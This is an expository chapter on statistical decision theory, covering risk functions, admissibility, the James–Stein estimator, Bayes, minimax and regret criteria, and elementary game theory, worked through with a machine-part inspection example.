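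This is an average over observations within one state, so calculating it doesn't require an opinion about how likely each state is. Wald added the expected cost of making the observations, and he allowed strategies in which the experimenter decides after each result whether to collect more data.

Suppose an inspector must either ship or scrap a machine part, which is good or faulty. Shipping a faulty part costs 10, scrapping a good one costs 2, and the correct choices cost nothing. A test flags 80% of faulty parts and 10% of good ones. If the inspector follows the test, she scraps flagged parts and ships the rest. When the part is good, she wrongly scraps it 10% of the time, so her risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. When it is faulty, the test misses it 20% of the time, so her risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2. With two test results and two actions, she has four strategies:

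| Strategy | Risk if the part is good | Risk if the part is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 |
| Always scrap | 2 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 1.8 | 8 |

Wald thought it reasonable to judge a strategy entirely by its risk function. A 20% chance of losing 10 then counts the same as a certain loss of 2. This is justified if the losses are von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with the sign reversed, because those utilities already reflect the inspector's attitude to gambles. It is harder to justify if 10 and 2 are sums of money.

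### Dominance

One strategy *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A strategy is *admissible* if no available strategy dominates it. Following the test dominates doing the opposite because its risk is lower in both states (0.2 versus 1.8 in one, and 2 versus 8 in the other).

Dominance does not rank the other three strategies. If the part is good, always shipping is best, following the test comes next and always scrapping is worst. If the part is faulty, the order is reversed. Wald therefore called the result a partial ordering. To choose among the three, the inspector needs another principle, such as comparing average risk, worst risk or regret.

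Checking for dominance doesn't require weighing one state against another. If the loss from shipping a faulty part were 10,000 instead of 10, every risk in the right-hand column would be a thousand times larger, but following the test would still dominate doing the opposite, and the other three strategies would still be unranked. So people can agree about dominance however much they disagree about how serious a faulty part is. But for the same reason, the inspector can't use dominance to decide whether a test this good is worth following when a faulty part could kill someone.

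Admissibility is therefore a weak requirement. Always shipping is admissible even though it ignores the test, because any strategy that sometimes scraps parts has a higher risk when the part is good.

A dominated strategy may look sensible. Wald considers someone who takes nine measurements of an unknown quantity, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and must say whether the quantity is above or below zero. She could use the mean or the median of the measurements. If the true value is 0.5, the mean gives the wrong answer 6.7% of the time and the median 11.0%. The mean is wrong less often for every true value except zero, so it dominates the median if all wrong answers are equally bad.

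### Mixing strategies

The inspector can also choose at random. Suppose she scraps every flagged part and tosses a coin to decide whether to scrap each of the others. Her risk is then 0.2 + 0.9 × ½ × 2 = 1.1 if the part is good, and 0.2 × ½ × 10 = 1 if it is faulty. Each risk is halfway between the risk of following the test and the risk of always scrapping, because she is equally likely to do either.

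A randomized strategy can dominate one that no definite strategy dominates. Suppose the test costs 1.5 per use. Following the test then has a risk of 1.7 for good parts and 3.5 for faulty ones. Always shipping is worse for faulty parts and always scrapping is worse for good ones, so neither dominates following the test. But if she skips the test and scraps three parts in four at random, her risks are 1.5 and 2.5, which are both lower. If the test costs less than about 1.17, no random mixture of shipping and scrapping dominates following it.

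We can show these facts geometrically by returning to the case of a free test and plotting each strategy as a point, with its risk for good parts on the horizontal axis and its risk for faulty parts on the vertical axis. The four definite strategies are the corners of a parallelogram. Always shipping is at the top left, always scrapping is at the bottom right, following the test is near the bottom left, and doing the opposite is near the top right. Randomizing between two strategies can give any point on the straight line between them, so the inspector can reach every point in the parallelogram.

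The set of all these points is the *risk set*. It is *convex*, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. With three states, it would be a solid body instead of a flat shape, but still convex for the same reason.

A strategy is dominated by any other whose point in the risk set lies directly to the left of its own, directly below it, or both lower and further left. If there is no such point, the strategy is admissible. The points of the admissible strategies form the set's *lower boundary*, which here consists of two edges, one from always shipping to following the test and the other from following the test to always scrapping.

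Hult's *Lecture 6* proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a general result for two states and two actions that identifies the same strategies without a drawing. The lemma uses the ratio of each test result's probability for a faulty part to its probability for a good one. This ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a flag and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for no flag. An admissible strategy scraps parts whose ratio is above a chosen threshold, ships those below it, and randomizes only when the ratio equals the threshold. Any threshold between 0.22 and 8 amounts to following the test. No threshold allows the opposite strategy, which scraps at 0.22 and ships at 8.

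Convexity also prevents the problem that arose with flat D. No other flat dominated it, but it was never the best choice at any fixed exchange rate between rent and travel, because its point lay in a hollow between A and B. A convex risk set has no such hollows, and the complete class theorem uses this to connect admissible strategies with weighted averages over the states.

### Forecasting by observed frequency

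Suppose a forecaster has watched n trials with the same unknown chance of success θ, of which S succeeded, and must give a probability that the next one will succeed. An obvious choice is the observed frequency, S/n. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, show that under the logarithmic rule this forecast is inadmissible for every n, because

(S + ½)/(n + 1)

dominates it. They assume that θ is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps:

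1. Whatever θ is, there is some chance, (1 − θ)ⁿ, that all n trials fail. The observed frequency then gives success a probability of zero.
2. The next trial may still succeed, and the logarithmic loss is then infinite. An infinite loss with any positive probability makes the average infinite, so the observed frequency has infinite risk in every state.
3. The other forecast is always strictly between 0 and 1, so its risk is finite in every state.

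If θ is 0.3, for example, ten trials in a row all fail 2.8% of the time. When that happens, the observed frequency gives success a probability of 0, while the adjusted forecast gives it 1/22, or about 4.5%.

The observed frequency is an inadmissible forecast even though it is self-consistent. After three successes in ten trials, the forecast is 0.3. If that is the true chance of success, the next forecast will be 4/11 with probability 0.3 and 3/11 with probability 0.7, which averages exactly 0.3. A forecaster who trusts the observed frequency therefore always expects her next forecast to equal her current one on average. But her risk depends on the true chance of success, which may differ from her forecast.

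The result says less about the quality of the observed frequency than it may seem to. Someone who ignores the data and always forecasts 50% has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, in every state. Since this is finite, she also dominates the observed frequency. In simulations with θ = 0.3, Polson and Zantedeschi kept the observed frequency at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, and compared its average loss with that of the adjusted forecast:

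| Trials observed | Observed frequency, kept away from 0 and 1 | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.286 | 0.694 |
| 10 | 0.757 | 0.658 |
| 25 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| 50 | 0.621 | 0.621 |

After 50 trials, the difference is too small to see. In practice, forecasters should avoid forecasting 0 or 1 from a small sample.

The dominance also depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the forecast and θ, with ten trials. If θ is 0.5, the adjusted forecast has the lower risk, at 0.021 compared with 0.025. If θ is 0.01, the observed frequency has the lower risk, at 0.0010 compared with 0.0028. So neither dominates the other. Even under the logarithmic rule, the proof of dominance works only because it excludes the state in which success is impossible. In that state, the observed frequency would forecast 0 every time and always be right.

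### Estimating several quantities at once

Suppose a laboratory measures p unrelated quantities once each. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors of the laboratory's estimates. If the laboratory reports its measurements as its estimates, each has an expected squared error of 1, so the risk is p in every state.

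Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that this strategy is admissible for one or two quantities but inadmissible for three or more. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, later gave an explicit strategy that dominates it. The *James–Stein estimator* multiplies every measurement by the same factor,

1 − (p − 2)/(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₚ²).

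If three measurements are 2, −1 and 2, their squares add up to 9, so the factor is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9 and the estimates are about 1.78, −0.89 and 1.78. Each estimate thus depends on all three measurements, even though the quantities measured are unrelated.

The risk of this strategy is

p − (p − 2)² × E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)],

where E stands for the expected value and K is a random whole number with a Poisson distribution, whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. The term after the minus sign is always positive, so the total risk is below p in every state. If all the true values are zero, K is always zero, and the risk is p − (p − 2) = 2, however many quantities there are. For ten quantities, the formula gives these total risks:

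| Distance of every true value from zero | Raw measurements | James–Stein estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

The improvement is possible because errors tend to push a set of measurements away from zero. On average, the sum of the squared measurements exceeds the sum of the squared true values by p. If the squares of 100 true values add up to 100, the squares of their measurements will add up to about 200. With many quantities, the statistician can estimate this excess quite accurately and shrink the measurements to correct for it. With only one or two, no correction lowers the risk in some states without raising it in others.

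The laboratory can shrink the measurements towards any set of values chosen in advance, not just zero, because the measurements tend to lie too far from any such point. Every choice gives a strategy that dominates using the raw measurements, but the improvement is largest when the true values are close to the chosen point. Stein concluded that any admissible strategy for three or more quantities must involve an arbitrary choice.

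The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. When the measurements are all close to zero, its factor can be negative, which reverses their signs. Replacing a negative factor with zero lowers the risk. But James and Stein thought it unlikely that any strategy treating all directions alike could do much better than theirs.

### Separate and joint admissibility

Each measurement is admissible as an estimate of its own quantity. As Stein notes, measuring unrelated quantities can't make it easier to estimate that one. A strategy that lowers the risk for one quantity in some states must therefore raise it in others. Yet when the laboratory adds up the errors of three or more quantities, the strategy made up of these admissible estimates is inadmissible.

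There is no contradiction, because the James–Stein estimator does not improve every estimate. Stein considers a case in which one true value is large and the rest are zero. Suppose one of 100 quantities is 10 and the other 99 are 0. The factor is about one half, so the estimate of the large quantity is only about 5, and its expected squared error rises from 1 to about 25. The total expected squared error of the other 99 falls from 99 to about 25, so the total for all 100 falls from 100 to about 50.

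In every state, the total gain is larger than the total loss. But the laboratory can't keep the gains and avoid the losses, because which estimates get worse depends on the true values, which it doesn't know. Stein proved that a combination of separately admissible strategies can be jointly inadmissible. The raw measurements were undominated as separate estimates, but that didn't make them the best choices, since some very bad strategies are undominated too. For example, always estimating zero for every quantity, whatever the measurements, is admissible even jointly, because no other strategy has zero risk when all the true values are zero.

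One objection is that the total error is often the wrong loss. If the 100 measurements are blood tests for 100 patients, a method that halves an unusual result harms the patient it belongs to, and smaller errors for the other 99 do not help that patient. Stein warned that so much error in one estimate may be intolerable for some purposes, and recommended dividing a large set of quantities into groups and shrinking each group separately. He also noted that there may be little or no improvement if the loss is the largest single error instead of the total.

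James and Stein addressed a different worry, that the result might depend on squared errors growing without limit or on errors being normally distributed. They proved that a similar improvement is possible when the loss rises ever more slowly with the total squared error, and stated a version for errors that need not be normally distributed. But both versions still add up the errors across quantities, so they don't help the patient. The objection seems right whenever different people bear different errors. It is much weaker for a warehouse that estimates demand for 100 products and pays for every mistake itself, provided that its cost grows with the total squared error.

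### Admissible by one criterion and not by another

Risk is not the only standard by which people judge statistical methods. Polson and Zantedeschi compare admissibility in Wald's sense with three other criteria:

- **Testing at any time.** An analyst keeps a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis and may stop whenever she likes, while the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis stays below a fixed limit. No other such measure may be at least as large throughout and sometimes larger.
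- **Coverage.** A method gives a set of values that contains the next observation with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. No method in the same family may achieve this with sets that are never longer on average and sometimes shorter.
- **Long-run average.** The average loss over time approaches the lowest loss available to someone who knows the state.

Polson and Zantedeschi prove that none of the four criteria implies any of the others by constructing, for every ordered pair, a system that meets the first criterion and fails the second. Most of these constructions are less surprising than the theorem sounds, because each system has four separate components and it is enough to combine, say, a good method for prediction sets with the inadmissible observed-frequency forecast. They acknowledge that the result may look like a matter of definition.

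A strategy can be admissible and still fail the long-run criterion. Someone who is certain that the chance of success is 0.3 will forecast 0.3 on every trial, whatever happens. Under the logarithmic rule this strategy is admissible, because any strategy that does as well when the chance really is 0.3 must also forecast 0.3 after every possible sequence of results, and so is the same strategy. But if the true chance is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.950 on every trial, compared with 0.611 for someone who knows the chance. The strategy fails the long-run criterion because this gap never closes.

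A limit on a test's error rate can fail when the test is used repeatedly. A standard test with a 5% limit on false alarms stays approximately within that limit when an analyst uses it once. Polson and Zantedeschi simulated applying it to a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and it wrongly rejected fairness at least once in 16.5% of runs. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 3.1%.

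The criteria can still be met together. If the true chance lies in a known range that excludes 0 and 1, a forecaster can start with a prior that spreads probability smoothly over the whole range and update it after each trial. Her forecasts are admissible, and her average loss approaches the lowest possible because the data eventually outweigh her prior.

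## Ranking strategies by average score, worst case or regret

Dominance leaves the inspector with three strategies that she can't rank: always shipping, following the test and always scrapping. To rank them, she has to combine each strategy's two risks into one number. Statisticians mainly use three criteria, and lower numbers are better under each:

- The *Bayes* criterion averages the risks, weighting each state by its prior probability.
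- The *minimax* criterion takes the highest risk.
- *Minimax regret* first subtracts from each risk the lowest risk that any available strategy has in that state. It then takes the highest result.

| Strategy | Risk if the part is good | Risk if the part is faulty | Average risk if 10% are faulty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 | 2 |
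| Always scrap | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |

Here the lowest risk in each state is zero, so every strategy's regret equals its risk.

### Averages, guarantees and the least favourable prior

Let p be the prior probability of a fault. The average risks are 10p for always shipping, 0.2 + 1.8p for following the test and 2 − 2p for always scrapping. The inspector should follow the test only when p is between about 0.024 and 0.474. Below that range she should always ship, and above it she should always scrap. Randomizing can't lower her average risk, because a mixture's average lies between the averages of the strategies in it.

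Randomizing does reduce the worst-case risk. Following the test and always scrapping each have a worst-case risk of 2, the first for a faulty part and the second for a good one. If the inspector always scraps with probability q and otherwise follows the test, her risk is 0.2 + 1.8q for a good part and 2 − 2q for a faulty one. Raising q increases the first risk and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q ≈ 0.474, where both are about 1.05.

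The worst case and the average are closely connected. Van Rooyen uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that the lowest worst-case risk equals the highest average risk that any prior can impose on someone who chooses the best strategy for it. Statisticians call that prior *least favourable*. For the inspector it is p ≈ 0.474, where following the test and always scrapping both have an average risk of 1.05 and nothing does better. (That p and q are equal is a coincidence of these numbers.)

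So the minimax strategy is also a best strategy for someone who expects nearly half of all parts to be faulty. Its risk is 1.05 whether 1% or 60% of parts are faulty, while the average risk of always shipping rises from 0.1 to 6.

### A loss that nobody can avoid

Suppose the factory also loses 5 in wasted material on every faulty part, whether the inspector ships it or scraps it. Each risk in the faulty column rises by 5:

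| Strategy | Risk if good | Risk if faulty | Worst case | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Always scrap | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The earlier mixture | 1.05 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 1.05 |

Every average risk rises by 5p, so the ranking by average stays the same. The regrets don't change either, because the lowest possible risk for a faulty part also rises by 5. But always scrapping now ranks first under the minimax criterion, because a faulty part is now the worst case for every strategy and always scrapping has the lowest risk in that case. It would still rank first if the loss from scrapping a good part were 4.9 instead of 2.

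Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe both prior-free criteria as versions of Wald's game against Nature. Nature's payoff is the inspector's risk plus an amount c that depends only on the state. For minimax, c is zero, and for minimax regret, it is minus the lowest risk available in that state. Once the prior is fixed, c adds the same amount to every strategy's average, so it can't affect which strategy is best. But it does affect which prior is least favourable. The unavoidable loss of 5 moves the least favourable prior for minimax from 0.474 to 1 but leaves the one for minimax regret at 0.474.

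Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, make the same point about averages. A strategy's average loss equals its average regret plus the average, across states, of the lowest possible loss in each state. The second term is the same for every strategy, so minimizing average loss and minimizing average regret give the same answer. The answers can differ only when strategies are ranked by their worst case.

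It is hard to defend scrapping more good parts because of a loss that scrapping doesn't reduce. Even if a total loss above 6 would bankrupt the factory, that is no reason to judge by the total if the losses are von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with the sign reversed, because they already include the harm of bankruptcy.

### Every admissible strategy fits some prior

In its simplest form, the *complete class theorem* assumes finitely many states, finite risks and some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, every admissible strategy (one that no other strategy dominates) has the lowest average risk for some prior.

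The reason is visible on the earlier graph, with the risk for good parts on the horizontal axis. Strategies with the same average risk c lie on the line

(1 − p) × (risk if good) + p × (risk if faulty) = c,

which has a slope of −(1 − p)/p. Lowering c slides the line down and to the left without changing its slope. The best strategies for p are the points of the risk set that the line touches last.

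The edge from always shipping to following the test has a slope of −40, which corresponds to p = 1/41, or about 0.024. The edge from following the test to always scrapping has a slope of about −1.11, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.474. The best strategy changes at these two probabilities. At each of them, the line lies along a whole edge, so every mixture on that edge is equally good. The minimax mixture is on the second edge. At a corner, the line can tilt without leaving the set, so following the test is best for a range of priors.

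The theorem runs this reasoning backwards, from a strategy to a prior:

1. The risk set is convex, so through any point on its lower boundary there is a *supporting line*, which touches the set there and has the whole set on one side.
2. Polson and Zantedeschi add to the set every point that is worse than an attainable one. The larger set is still convex, and the strategy is still on its boundary, so they can choose a line that supports the larger set too.
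3. Neither state can have a negative weight in the equation of this line. If one did, raising the risk in that state would eventually lead to the wrong side of the line.
4. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the strategy has the lowest average risk under them.

With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line. With infinitely many states, an admissible strategy may be only a limit of best strategies. For example, suppose we estimate a quantity from a single measurement whose error is normally distributed with variance 1. Using the measurement as the estimate is admissible under squared loss, but it is not best for any prior. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the best estimate is v/(v + 1) times the measurement, which approaches the measurement as v grows but never reaches it.

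Convexity matters here because a convex set of strategies includes random mixtures. When the test cost 1.5 per use, a random mixture dominated following the test, though no definite strategy did. Following the test also isn't best for any prior, because its average risk is at least 1.7, while for every p either always shipping or always scrapping has an average risk of at most 1.67. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove a general version of this link that also covers choices between monetary lotteries and between experiments. They conclude that someone who assumes only that people avoid dominated options often can't narrow the prediction further, because every remaining option is best in some situation.

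### When a best strategy is dominated

The converse of the theorem does not hold for every prior. Suppose the inspector could also send all parts to a second scrapyard, where scrapping a good part has a loss of 3 instead of 2. If she is certain that the part is faulty, both scrapyards have an average risk of zero, so using the second is a best strategy for p = 1, even though the first dominates it. Van Rooyen states the theorem as an equivalence with no condition on the prior, which is too strong.

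Such cases can't arise with finitely many states if the prior gives each of them a positive probability. Any strategy that dominated a best one would then have a strictly lower average, which is impossible. Whatever the prior, a best strategy is also admissible if it is the only best one. For example, always shipping is the only best strategy at p = 0.

When there are infinitely many states, a prior may give each one zero probability, so an improvement in only one state doesn't change the average risk. Polson and Zantedeschi therefore require the risks to vary continuously with the state, and the prior to give positive probability to every neighbourhood. An improvement in one state then extends to nearby states and lowers the average.

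An admissible strategy may not be best for any prior that gives every state positive probability. For example, forecasting a 0.3 chance of success whatever one observes is admissible under the logarithmic rule. But if 0.3 and 0.7 are the only possible chances, this strategy is best only for a prior that rules out 0.7, because anyone who gave 0.7 some probability would forecast more than 0.3. Cheng and Börgers show that if there are finitely many states, and the chooser has a finite list of strategies and can mix them, a strategy is admissible exactly when it is best for some prior that gives every state positive probability.

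Van Rooyen says that picking an admissible strategy is equivalent to picking a prior. This is mathematically true, but it doesn't show what anybody believes. An inspector who follows the test may think 5% of parts are faulty, or 40%, or have no opinion. Lim and Park likewise warn that a least favourable prior need not describe the beliefs of the person who uses the minimax strategy.

### No free lunch from a uniform average

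Giving every possibility the same weight to avoid choosing a prior achieves little for search problems, as David Wolpert and William Macready showed in 1997 with a *no-free-lunch theorem*.

Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. A searcher may open two boxes, and her score is the number of coins she finds. There are eight possible arrangements. Consider three strategies, all of which open A first:

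| Second box | Average score over all eight arrangements | Average score if A and B always match |
|---|---|---|
| B, whatever is in A | 1 | 1 |
| B if A has a coin, otherwise C | 1 | 1.25 |
| C if A has a coin, otherwise B | 1 | 0.75 |

With any strategy that doesn't involve opening the same box twice, the searcher finds two coins in two of the eight arrangements, one coin in four and none in two. The first box she opens holds a coin in half of the arrangements. Whatever she finds, she then opens a different box, which holds a coin in half of the arrangements consistent with that first result. So each sequence of two results occurs in exactly two of the eight arrangements.

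In general, if there are n boxes and each can have m different contents, any sequence of k results occurs in mⁿ⁻ᵏ arrangements, whichever strategy is used. All strategies therefore have the same average score whenever the score depends only on the results. The theorem doesn't cover scores that also count computing time, for instance.

This result assumes that every arrangement is equally likely, though people sometimes take it to mean that no search method is better than any other. Under that prior, the contents of the opened boxes are no evidence about the others. If A and B are known to match, the second strategy is better than the third. A person looking for oil or a lost key expects, with good reason, that nearby places will be alike in some respects.

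The minimax criterion doesn't rank the strategies either, since they all find nothing when all the boxes are empty. Minimax regret does rank some of them. Any definite strategy can miss the only coin, which is a regret of 1. A searcher who picks two boxes at random has a maximum regret of 2/3, which occurs when there are two coins and she finds 4/3 on average instead of 2.

A uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the inspector treats "good" and "faulty" as equally likely, she should always scrap. If she divides good parts into painted and unpainted ones and gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3, she should follow the test. Dividing a state this way does not change the worst case or the regret.

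### What each criterion gives up

Theorists compare these criteria by looking for axioms that one satisfies and another doesn't. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) was an early study of this kind. Stoye (2011) gives axioms for all three criteria, for dominance, and for Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, which takes a fixed weighted average of the best and worst cases. Stoye finds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence is the axiom that favours minimax regret over minimax.

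The inspector's problem shows why. Suppose she chooses a strategy, and then a coin toss decides whether she or a colleague will handle the part. The colleague always ships. By independence, this shouldn't change how she ranks her strategies, because her choice makes no difference when the colleague handles the part. Her risks are now:

| Her strategy | Risk if good | Risk if faulty |
|---|---|---|
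| Always ship | 0 | 10 |
| Follow the test | 0.1 | 6 |
| Always scrap | 1 | 5 |

These are half the original risks, plus an extra 5 for a faulty part. Mixing every strategy with the same third one always shrinks the risks and adds a fixed amount in each state. The ranking by average or by regret stays the same. Following the test and always scrapping originally tied under the minimax criterion, but always scrapping now ranks higher.

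A different weakness of minimax regret is that removing one strategy can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose the test improves slightly and catches 81% of faulty parts, so the risk of following it is 1.9 for a faulty part. Among the unmixed strategies, following the test has a highest regret of 1.9 and always scrapping has 2, so following the test ranks higher. Now a new regulation forbids always shipping, which she wasn't going to do anyway. The lowest available risk for a good part rises from 0 to 0.2, which reduces the highest regret of always scrapping to 1.8. Following the test still has 1.9, so always scrapping now ranks higher.

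Economists say that such a ranking violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats such violations as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. It is less clear whether the violation is also irrational. If regret means falling short of what was possible, it has to depend on what was possible. But the regulation doesn't change the inspector's losses on any part, so a factory that cares only about those losses has no reason to change its method.

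| | Average | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a prior | yes | no | no |
| Order can change when all strategies suffer the same extra loss in one state | no | yes | no |
| Order of two strategies can depend on a third | no | no | yes |

If a complete ranking of risk functions satisfies independence and continuity, and never places a dominated strategy above one that dominates it, then it ranks strategies by their average risk under some prior. The proof is much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Anyone who rejects priors must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. For example, people who use only dominance give up completeness.

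The usual objection to the Bayes criterion is that a prior may be hard to find. Lim and Park give the example of a development economist evaluating a programme of cash payments. She may have well-founded expectations about what studies of such programmes find, but no idea how to assign probabilities to every joint distribution of the recipients' possible outcomes. The objection is weaker when there are many observations and few states. Park and Lee prove that with finitely many states and actions, the lowest possible average regret falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. As long as every state has positive prior probability, the rate doesn't depend on the prior or on the sizes of the losses. If the inspector could repeat her test independently, each further test would eventually cut the average regret by about 29%, whether the loss from shipping a faulty part is 10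 or 10,000.

Avoiding an explicit prior can also lead to a strange implicit one. Lim and Park consider a choice between two medical treatments after a trial in which 1,100 patients are assigned by fair coin tosses. Every least favourable prior for minimax regret assigns probability 1 to the treatments' success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points. Hardly anyone believes that before a trial, and the resulting strategy can recommend the treatment that did much worse in the trial.

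*Gamma-minimax* is a compromise between using one prior and using none. It judges each strategy by its worst average over a set of plausible priors. If the inspector is confident that between 1% and 10% of parts are faulty, the highest average risk is 1 for always shipping, 0.38 for following the test and 1.98 for always scrapping. She should follow the test, even without knowing the exact rate. Gamma-minimax seems the most sensible approach when records narrow down the prior without settling it. For a factory with years of reliable records, a plain average is better.

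### Axioms for the worst case

Li (2026), in *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk*, examines what someone must accept in order to rank strategies by their worst case. Besides completeness, transitivity, continuity and respect for dominance, there are three main axioms, which Li adapts from earlier work in economics:

- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two strategies with a third whose risk is the same in every state doesn't change their order.
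- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two strategies tie, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.
- **Maximal caution.** A strategy is at least as good as a constant risk k only if its own risk is at most k in every state.

The inspector's worst-case ranking satisfies all three axioms. For example, following the test and always scrapping each have a worst risk of 2, while tossing a coin to choose between them has a worst risk of 1.1. The second axiom is attractive because the coin toss protects her against being wrong about the state. The third is much harder to accept because it ranks a strategy with a risk of 1.01 in one state and zero in 999 others below one with a risk of 1 in all of them. Without it, the other axioms allow strategies to be ranked by their worst average risk over a smaller set of priors, as in Gamma-minimax. Stoye finds that certainty independence,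 by contrast, is not crucial to the minimax principle.

Li mainly studies *local asymptotic minimax risk*, a version of the criterion for large samples. Statisticians often can't calculate the worst case for the sample they have, so they study what happens as samples grow. If they compared the same few states throughout, the data would eventually distinguish them almost perfectly and the problem would become trivial. They therefore compare states near a fixed value and move them closer to it as the sample grows, so that the problem stays equally hard.

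The literature contains two definitions of this risk. When a method's worst-case risk keeps fluctuating as the sample grows, one definition takes the lowest level that it keeps returning to, and the other takes the highest. Li illustrates the difference with an estimator that reports the sample mean if the sample size is a power of 10 and otherwise adds an error. On a scale where the sample mean always has a risk of 1, the added error can raise the risk to 101. The estimator's risk is therefore 1 by the first definition, which is as good as any estimator's, and 101 by the second.

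Standard arguments that a method is efficient don't settle which definition is right, or even rule out using different definitions for different methods. Suppose that as the sample size grows, one method's risk alternates between 1 and 5 while another's alternates in step between 2 and 10. A rule that mixed definitions could score the first by its higher value, 5, and the second by its lower value, 2. It would then rank the second method ahead, even though its risk is higher at every sample size.

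Li proposes choosing between the two definitions by asking whether hedging should count as an improvement. Suppose one method has a risk of 1 for even sample sizes and 3 for odd ones, and another has the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a risk of 2 for every sample size, which is an improvement from 3 under the second definition but a deterioration from 1 under the first. Li prefers the second definition, which seems right, since someone who doesn't yet know her sample size has no reason to score each method as if the size will suit it. The definitions agree whenever the risk approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, as it does for most methods in use.

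### When another player chooses

The inspector has no reason to think that anyone selects parts to harm her. In a game, the result depends on another player's strategy instead of a state, and that player may well want her to lose.

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability q, her expected payoff is 2q − 1 against heads and 1 − 2q against tails. Showing either side with certainty guarantees her only −1, because the other player may show the opposite side. At q = ½ both expected payoffs are 0, so the even mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 0, although she still wins or loses 1 in any single round.

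The minimax criterion is much more reasonable here than at the factory, because an opponent who can predict her move will exploit it. But it is not always best. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, always showing heads wins an average of 0.2 per round, while the even mixture averages zero.

In *rock-paper-scissors*, the relation "beats" doesn't even give a ranking of the moves. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no function can represent it, just as none could represent Jack's circular preferences. There is no difficulty in scoring *pairs* of moves, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A ranking of single moves appears only once we fix how the other player behaves:

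| Move | Score if the opponent plays rock half the time and the others a quarter each | Score if the opponent plays all three equally |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

Rock ranks first against an opponent who favours scissors instead. All strategies tie against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, much as they did for the searcher who gave every arrangement equal weight.

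Dominance can seem safer, since it doesn't depend on what the other player does. But in the *prisoner's dilemma* it leads to a result that both players dislike. Two prisoners must separately decide whether to confess. Each cares only about the length of his own sentence:

| His choice | Years if the other stays silent | Years if the other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 10 |
| Confess | 0 | 5 |

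Confessing is better in both columns, so it dominates staying silent. Yet if both prisoners confess, each gets five years instead of the one year each would have got if both had stayed silent. The argument for confessing assumes that the other prisoner's choice stays the same, but reaching the better outcome requires both choices to change, and neither prisoner controls both. Similarly, Stein's laboratory could use estimates that were admissible one at a time but not together, but it chooses all its estimates itself and can switch to a better combination.

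### Best responses and equilibrium

A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do. It is like a best strategy for a prior, but with a belief about the other players replacing the probabilities for states. In matching pennies, heads is a best response for the first player if she believes the other will show heads at least half the time. Cheng and Börgers' results imply that in a two-player game with finitely many moves, a move is a best response to some belief exactly when no other move or mixture of moves is strictly better whatever the opponent does. Staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not a best response to any belief.

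A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Both prisoners confessing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and so is each player choosing heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomize.

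A player's equilibrium strategy doesn't always rank above her other strategies. In matching pennies, when the second player mixes evenly, the first player gets 0 on average whether she shows heads, shows tails or mixes. Her even mixture is part of the equilibrium because any other choice would give the second player a reason to stop mixing evenly.

An equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another combination of strategies. Suppose two friends are to meet at a café or at a station and can't contact each other. Each gets 2 if they meet at the café, 1 if they meet at the station and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the café is an equilibrium, but so is both going to the station, since a friend who went to the café alone would get 0 instead of 1. Both friends rank meeting at the station below meeting at the café.

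Some games have a function of the players' combined choices that rises whenever a player switches to a better response, so that its peaks are equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of prisoners who confess is such a function. It is highest when both confess, although both would prefer that neither did. Matching pennies has no such function for definite choices of heads or tails. If both coins show heads, the second player gains by switching to tails. The first player then gains by switching to tails, the second by switching back to heads, and the first by switching back too. Both coins now show heads again, so the function would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

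## Whether the best strategy consists of the best single choices

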